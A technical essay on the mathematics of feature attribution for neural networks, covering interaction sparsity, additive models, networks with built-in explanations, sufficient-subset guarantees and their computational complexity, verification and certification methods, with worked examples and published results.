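The original theorem covers only AND effects. In 2024, *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* acknowledged that sparsity "has not been proven" when AND and OR effects are used together. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) splits the output into an AND part and an OR part and applies the theorem to each. Each part must then satisfy the theorem's conditions, which is not guaranteed even if the network's whole output satisfies them.

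Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, drop the limit on order but keep monotonicity and add smoothness, which limits how abruptly the average output's rate of increase can change as more features become present. Across convolutional networks, a point-cloud network and language models with up to 14 billion parameters, they found between 10 and 79 large effects on average. The 100 largest effects explained 99.7% of the variation in the masked outputs. Repeating the measurement on the same networks with random weights would show how much of this compression comes from training.

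The theory is still incomplete. Zhang and colleagues generated 10,000 random sequences of averages that satisfied the two criteria, and they report the 95th percentile of the main term in their bound. This simulation describes typical cases but does not establish a limit for every network. The bound also divides by a cancellation factor that they have measured but not derived, which averaged 0.38 for language models and 0.25 for convolutional networks.

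Both criteria concern only the averages, so they can't exclude effects that cancel. For example, suppose each of ten features has an effect of 1. Suppose also that half of the 120 sets of three features have an effect of +1 and the other half −1, and likewise for the 210 sets of four and the 252 sets of five. The average output with m features present is then exactly m, which is monotone and smooth, yet the function has 592 AND effects of equal magnitude. The cancellation factor for these effects is about 0.02, so the measured values suggest that the tested networks are not like this, though they don't show why.

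### Low order and agreement between methods

Sparsity would not make attribution methods agree. The running example g(x₁, x₂) = x₁²x₂ has a single interaction effect, and the four standard formulas still give it four different attributions. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues would also still apply, because the models in their proof each respond to only one feature and so have at most one effect.

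The methods do agree when the order of the effects is low enough. If every effect involves a single feature throughout the input space, the model has the form

f(x) = c + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

which statisticians call a generalized additive model. With the same baseline, occlusion, the Shapley value and IG all give feature i the score fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(x′ᵢ). Gradient×Input can still differ if fᵢ is curved. Sebastian Bordt and Ulrike von Luxburg showed in 2022 that Shapley values recover models of this kind, and that an extension with scores for sets of up to k features recovers models with interactions up to order k.

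We can use this link to test whether a model is additive. With a fixed baseline, we plot each feature's Shapley value against the feature's own value for many inputs. If the model is additive, the points for each feature lie on one curve. Conversely, if this holds for every feature over the whole input space, completeness implies that f is the sum of those curves plus a constant, so it is additive. For g, x₁ = 1 has a score of 1/2 when x₂ is 1 and 1 when x₂ is 2, so the points don't lie on one curve. The curves also show slopes, which can't be read from a single score.

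Different attribution methods give a feature nearly equal scores when the model is nearly additive. For 3x₁ + 0.1x₁²x₂ at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, the score of x₁ is 3.05 under the Shapley value, 3.07 under IG and 3.1 under occlusion. A feature's Shapley value and occlusion score differ by at most the total size of the interaction effects that involve it. This bound does not hold for IG, because interactions that vanish at the corners can still be nonzero along its path, as with x₁(1 − x₁)x₂.

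Real networks seem to rely mostly on low-order effects, but they are not additive. An additive model of ten words has at most ten effects, while the language models in the first experiment averaged 29 to 51 large ones. Zhang and colleagues also trained two image classifiers on separate halves of a dataset and compared their effects. More than 70% of the single-feature effects in one also appeared in the other, compared with about a third of the six-feature effects. Single-feature and pairwise effects dominated early in training, and medium- and high-order effects grew again once the network began to overfit. Attribution methods may therefore agree more on networks that generalise well, but nobody has derived a bound on the methods' disagreement from a network's generalisation.

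### Building the attribution into the model

Another approach is to design the network so that the scores are part of its calculation. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, call an explanation aligned if it meets three conditions: the model itself produces the scores, a simple operation turns them directly into the prediction, and they refer to features that people can interpret. Corentin Lobet and Francesca Chiaromonte work at the Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies in Italy, and Chiaromonte also works at Penn State University. Their networks, called PiNets, have the form

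f(x) = a + π₁(x) · z₁ + … + πₙ(x) · zₙ

Here z₁ to zₙ are interpretable features, such as pixels, and a neural network calculates new coefficients πᵢ for each input. Earlier models of this form, known as self-explaining neural networks, also learned the features. Lobet and Chiaromonte object that learning both the features and the coefficients combines two black boxes.

Alignment determines very little about the scores. We can write the running example as (x₁x₂) · x₁ + 0 · x₂, or as 0 · x₁ + x₁² · x₂. Both are valid networks of this form, and at (1, 1) their coefficients are (1, 0) and (0, 1). In the first, x₂ has a coefficient of zero, but changing x₂ still changes the output because the coefficient of x₁ depends on x₂.

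Their own experiments show the same weakness. On artificial images of shapes, a PiNet with a very simple layer for producing coefficients classified the images accurately, but its coefficients located the relevant shapes hardly better than chance. Better-designed versions located them well. When the cutoff for the scores was tuned for both methods, PiNets matched Grad-CAM only with extra techniques, such as training the network to give the same answer on its own highlighted image. Lobet and Chiaromonte report no loss of predictive accuracy. Their main measure is how well the scores match the object in the picture, so it tests whether the scores are true of the data more than whether they are true of the model.

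Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs (2026) apply a similar idea to a much larger model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. The company's language model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters. It passes its predictions through a layer of concepts, drawn from a library of over 33,000, and adds up their contributions. The score for each possible next word therefore splits exactly into a part for each concept and a remainder that the concepts don't capture. This doesn't guarantee that each concept's label is accurate.

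For input words, the model provides a better baseline rather than an exact sum. It is trained to restore randomly hidden words, so a masked input resembles its training data. If perfectly trained, it outputs the probability of a word given the visible words, so masking gives the conditional value function for probabilities without a separate network to estimate it. Two words that always occur together can share the credit, which is faithful to this model because it can rely on either word when the other is hidden. We still have to choose how to divide the interactions among the words.

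Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models, which were trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of making the model interpretable from the effect of less training. In a fairer test, Madsen and colleagues also trained models with and without the concept layer over a thousandfold range of computation. They found a small, constant shift in the exponents of the scaling laws and concluded that the loss in performance does not grow with scale. That doesn't follow from a constant shift alone, because a difference of 0.01 in an exponent changes the result by 7% for every thousandfold increase in computation. They also report that interpretability improved with scale, by measures they defined themselves.

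### A solution for new models only

Built-in attributions avoid one objection to the usual methods because each score has a definite role in the model's calculation. We can test that role by changing a concept's contribution and observing the output. For someone about to build a system, this may be worth a modest loss of accuracy.

Networks with built-in scores do not determine which attribution of a given function is correct. The two networks for g above compute the same function but have different built-in scores, so the attribution depends on the choice of architecture and training instead of the choice of attribution method. Built-in scores also do not help a lender who has already refused an applicant using an ordinary network. The lender could train a new network with built-in scores to imitate the old one, but those scores would explain only the new network. Even if the old and new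 networks agreed on every past applicant, they could still respond differently when one of the applicant's features changes.

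## Guarantees about sufficient features, and what they cost to compute

We can explain a prediction by proving that a few features guarantee it, instead of scoring every feature. For example, two entries in a loan application might guarantee that the lender's network refuses it, whatever the other entries are. This claim is either true or false, and an auditor can test it without choosing between the Shapley value and IG. However, ruling out every exception can take far longer than running the network.

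### Certain and probable sufficiency

In symbols, a sufficient subset for the prediction at x is a set S for which

class of f(x_S, y_R) = class of f(x), for every y

where y supplies the values of the remaining features R. A single strange input is enough to break this guarantee, so Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, study a weaker one for models with binary inputs and outputs. They call S δ-relevant if

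P( f(y) = f(x) | y_S = x_S ) ≥ δ

when each free feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability. One of their functions is (x₁ AND x₂) OR (NOT x₃), which outputs 1 at (1, 1, 1).

| Features held fixed | Probability that the output stays 1 |
|---|---|
| none | 5/8 |
| x₁ alone, or x₂ alone | 3/4 |
| x₃ alone | 1/4 |
| x₃ with either x₁ or x₂ | 1/2 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 |
| all three | 1 |

The only minimal sufficient subset, from which no feature can be removed, is {x₁, x₂}. For δ = 3/4, either of those features is enough alone, and for δ = 0.6 the empty set qualifies, because the function outputs 1 on at least 60% of inputs. Since the output being explained is 1, the probability that fixing the features in S preserves it equals the marginal value function v(S) for uniform data. The Shapley value averages the changes in v(S) as each feature is added, which gives (7/24, 7/24, −5/24), while δ-relevance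 depends only on which sets reach the threshold.

Adding x₃ to {x₁} lowers the probability from 3/4 to 1/2. Fixing more features can never undo certain sufficiency, because it leaves fewer inputs that could break the guarantee. We can therefore find a minimal sufficient subset by freeing features one at a time. With probabilities, this procedure can stop too early. Suppose two features each take the values 1, 2 and 3 with equal probability, and a model outputs "yes" unless exactly one of them is 1. At (1, 1), the probability of "yes" is 1 with both features fixed, 1/3 with one fixed and 5/9 with none fixed. For δ = 1/2, we could free both features together but neither alone, so the procedure keeps both. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) calls such a set locally minimal, and proves that we can find one in polynomial time for decision trees and several other kinds of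 model.

### How hard the questions are

With 30 features there are 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, ways to choose which features to mask. A computer that runs the network 10,000 times per second would need about 30 hours to try them all. With 40 features it would need about three and a half years.

Complexity theory asks whether a cleverer algorithm could avoid this growth. Problems in the class P have algorithms whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. The other classes that matter here are:

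- NP: a "yes" answer has a proof that we can check quickly. To show that changing three features can flip a prediction, we name the three changes.
- coNP: a "no" answer has such a proof. To show that a set is not sufficient, we give one counterexample.
- Σ₂ᵖ: we have to guess a set, and checking the guess is itself a coNP problem.
- #P: we have to count solutions, such as the masked inputs with an output of 1.
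- NP^PP: we have to guess a set and then decide whether a probability reaches a threshold, which is about as hard as counting.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for a complete problem in any of these five classes, and most researchers believe that none exists.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares three kinds of model with binary inputs. One kind is decision diagrams, which include decision trees.

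| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear classifiers | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features flip the prediction? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Is this set sufficient? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most k features? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With these features fixed, how many inputs get output 1? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

For a linear classifier, we can check whether a set of features is sufficient by setting every feature outside the set to its least favourable value and running the classifier once. This doesn't work for a network in general, because the least favourable value of one feature can depend on the values of the others. Linear classifiers are easier on one question and decision diagrams on another, so the table does not rank them. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that computational difficulty is the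 right definition of interpretability.

Probable sufficiency is harder still. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that deciding whether a δ-relevant set of at most k features exists is NP^PP-complete for any δ in [1/2, 1). Their proof is for Boolean circuits, which they treat as special cases of neural networks. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) shows that the problem is in NP for decision trees.

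How hard Shapley values are to compute depends on the data as well as the model. If the features are independent, computing Shapley values is exactly as hard as computing the model's average output, according to *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020). The Shapley values give the average because, by completeness, they add up to f(x) minus the average. To get the Shapley value of feature i from average outputs, suppose every other feature keeps its value in x with probability p and is otherwise drawn from the data. The average output is then a polynomial in p whose coefficients depend on the sums of v(S) over sets of each size. Computing this average for n values of p, first with feature i fixed and then with it drawn from the data, gives all the sums that the Shapley formula needs.

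The average is easy to compute for a decision tree, because we can add up the leaves' values weighted by their probabilities, but it is intractable for logistic regression. The same paper proves that computing Shapley values is #P-hard when the distribution is the list of training examples, and it classifies even linear regression as intractable for some distributions.

That last result is consistent with the simple formula for a linear model, in which a feature's score is its weight times its distance from the mean, because the formula gives marginal Shapley values. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) points out that earlier complexity results mostly concerned conditional values, although popular programs such as KernelSHAP usually compute marginal ones. The choice of value function therefore affects the running time as well as the scores.

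### What approximation can still guarantee

All of these results concern the worst case. They show that no fast algorithm is likely to work for every network, but the problem may be easy for a particular trained network. Wäldchen and colleagues note that people regularly solve many NP-hard optimisation problems in practice.

Sampling makes it easy to check a given set S. We keep the features in S fixed, draw the others at random and count how often the prediction stays the same. Distinguishing a δ-relevant set from one that is not even (δ − 0.1)-relevant takes 220 samples to keep the chance of error below 1/3, and 922 to keep it below 1%, regardless of the number of features. The test is unreliable only if the true probability lies between δ − 0.1 and δ.

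Finding a small set remains hard even with this tolerance. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor d^(1−α) of the smallest size, for d features and any α between 0 and 1. Returning all d features guarantees a factor of d, so the theorem rules out almost any useful guarantee about size. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019), a companion paper, gives a heuristic that finds small sets on image tasks but does not guarantee that they are close to the smallest.

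Shapley values are easier to approximate. Suppose the output lies between 0 and 1 and the baseline is a single input. Averaging a feature's marginal contribution over 2,951 random orders then gives its Shapley value to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, however many features there are. This is too imprecise to rank two features whose values differ by 0.01, and in an image with thousands of pixels, most values may be smaller than the error.

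### Verifying a subset

A neural-network verifier either finds an input that meets given conditions and gets a different class, or proves that none exists. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) uses a verifier to find minimal sufficient subsets. The free features can move only within a distance ε of their original values, so the guarantee covers only inputs near x. The standard algorithm starts with every feature fixed and queries the verifier once per feature to check whether that feature can be freed, so an input with n features needs n queries.

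Bassan and colleagues shorten the queries by merging units that behave alike, which produces a smaller network. For each class, the smaller network returns a range that always contains the original network's score. Their example is a simplified network with three inputs and three hidden units. At the input (0, 1, 1), its scores are 15 for class 1 and 46 for class 2, and free features can take any value from 0 to 1.

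| Fixed features | Hidden units merged | Range for class 1 | Range for class 2 | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ and x₃ | none | 15 to 22 | 46 to 55 | Proven |
| x₂ and x₃ | all three | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 | Proven |
| x₃ | all three | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | Undecided |
| x₃ | two | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | Proven |

The overlap in the third row may come from the merging, which widens the ranges. So the algorithm takes an input on which the small network fails and runs the original network on it. If the original also changes its class, the feature must stay fixed. Otherwise the algorithm splits some of the merged units and tries again. Bassan and colleagues prove that it ends with the same subset as the standard algorithm.

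They tested the method on 100 images from each of three datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB).

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, original network | 208 s | 1,838 s | 23,504 s |
| Average time, merged network | 122 s | 1,181 s | 10,235 s |
| Sufficient subsets from Anchors | 25% | 3% | 17% |
| Sufficient subsets from SIS | 22% | 0% | 6% |

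Anchors and SIS choose their subsets by sampling. Their low sufficiency rates make them look worse than they are, because one rare counterexample makes a subset insufficient even if it works for almost every input. The verified subsets are proven sufficient, but computing one for a traffic sign took almost three hours on average. They can also be too large to read. With a limit of 100 seconds per image, the average subset for a digit contained 204 of the 784 pixels, compared with 409 for the standard algorithm. Bassan and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models.

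### Smoothing the model

*Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) gives guarantees for a weaker property that can be certified on larger networks. The method selects features from an attribution, for example the top quarter, and sets the rest to zero. The selection is stable if restoring any combination of the zeroed features leaves the predicted class unchanged. The guarantee covers only two values for each feature outside the selection, its original value and zero, whereas a sufficient subset must preserve the prediction for every allowed value.

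Their method replaces the classifier with its average output over randomly masked copies of the input, in which each feature survives with probability λ. Restoring one feature can affect only the copies in which it survives, so it changes each class probability by at most λ. The gap between the two most likely classes then shrinks by at most 2λ per restored feature, and the class cannot change while the number of restored features is below

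(probability of the top class − probability of the second class) / 2λ

If these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.05 on the selected features, the certificate covers one restored feature at λ = 1/4. It would cover three at λ = 1/8 if the gap between them stayed the same, but the heavier masking tends to reduce the gap. A second certificate uses the gap on the full input and covers the removal of a few unselected features.

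The proof doesn't require features to be kept or masked independently of each other, so Xue and colleagues designed a set of 64 masks that gives the exact average. Masking 64 image patches independently would require 2⁶⁴ masks. They applied the method to a vision transformer, the language model RoBERTa, and ResNet50, which has about 25 million weights.

The certificates are nevertheless small. The gap cannot exceed 1, so at λ = 1/8 the formula cannot exceed 4 of the 64 patches. When the team searched for additions that changed the class, the class often stayed the same after changes to as much as half of the image, so the certificates appear very conservative. Accuracy also fell as λ decreased, most sharply for ResNet50. At λ = 0 every feature disappears, so the classifier gives the same answer for every input and every selection is stable. The guarantee also applies only to the averaged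 classifier, not the original one.

*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) estimates the stability rate without changing the model. This rate is the share of all additions of up to r features to the selected ones that leave the prediction unchanged. In one example, a vision transformer classifies an image as a sea turtle from the features that LIME selected, but adding three more features changes the prediction to "coral reef". The algorithm samples additions at random and counts how many preserve the prediction. With 738 samples, the estimate is within 0.05 of the true rate with 95% confidence, for any model and any number of features. If 59 samples all preserve the prediction, we can be 95% confident that at most 5% of additions change it.

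The second test allows many exceptions, although Jin and colleagues present it as a certificate of full stability. Suppose an explanation selects 16 of 64 patches and r = 3. There are 18,473 possible additions of up to three patches, so a 5% exception rate would allow 923 of them to change the prediction. About 94% of the additions contain exactly three patches, so the stability rate depends little on smaller ones. It could exceed 99% even if all 48 single-patch additions changed the prediction.

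### A prover and an adversary

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022) builds the guarantee into the training of a new classifier, called Arthur, that sees only a few features of each input. A program called Merlin selects features that help Arthur find the right class, and another called Morgana selects features that lead it to the wrong one.

Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur could develop a code. Suppose every photograph of a cat or a dog also contains grass and sky. If Merlin sends grass for cats and sky for dogs, Arthur is always right, although neither feature distinguishes the animals. Morgana can break this code by sending grass from a photograph of a dog, which Arthur would classify as a cat.

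The guarantee is based on two error rates measurable on test data: how often Arthur fails with Merlin's features, and how often Morgana leads Arthur to the wrong class. If both are low, Merlin's features must carry at least a certain amount of information about the class. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), which applies the same game to concepts extracted from the input, states the conditions for two-class problems. In the ideal version, Arthur and Morgana play optimally. In practice, Morgana has to search a huge number of feature sets, and if her search is weak, the measured rate at which she misleads Arthur will be too low.

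The bound also weakens when features are spread across one class but concentrated in a few inputs of the other. Suppose 100 images of class A each contain a different mark, and one of the 100 images of class B contains all 100 marks. Every image of class B also has a symbol that never appears in class A. Merlin sends the mark for class A and the symbol for class B, so Arthur is always right, and Morgana succeeds on only one image in 200. Yet each mark appears once in each class, so it carries no information about the class. To exclude such cases, the theorem must include a limit on how unevenly the features cluster, which the two error rates do not measure.

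Even with that limit, the guarantee concerns information about the true class, so it is a guarantee about the data. It also applies only to networks trained for the purpose, as built-in scores do.

### What a certificate establishes

The verifier gives the strongest guarantee about an existing network, but the subset it returns depends on ε. Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" when the running example g(x₁, x₂) = x₁²x₂ exceeds 1/2, and we explain its output at (1, 1).

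| Each free feature may move by up to | Minimal sufficient subsets |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | the empty set |
| 0.25 | {x₁} and {x₂} |
| 0.4 | {x₁} |
| 0.6 | {x₁, x₂} |

All four rows are correct. In the first, the answer cannot change anywhere in the region, so no feature needs fixing. In the second, the standard algorithm returns {x₂} if it tries to free x₁ first, and {x₁} if it starts with x₂. The third row reflects the square on x₁, because lowering x₁ by 0.4 reduces g to 0.36, while lowering x₂ by the same amount reduces it only to 0.6. Even in that row, the certificate doesn't measure how much more x₁ matters, and in the last row it treats the two features alike.

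To find what a single certificate leaves out, we could ask whether a given feature belongs to any minimal sufficient subset. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (2022) shows that this question is in P for decision trees. For neural networks, it shows only that the question is in Σ₂ᵖ, the class of problems that can be solved by guessing a set and then solving a coNP problem to check it.

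A refused loan applicant who is given a sufficient subset knows that no allowed change to the other entries can reverse the decision. But changing an entry in the subset may not help either, because another sufficient subset may guarantee the same refusal. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, either alone is sufficient for x₁ OR x₂ to be 1, so changing x₁ to 0 doesn't change the output.
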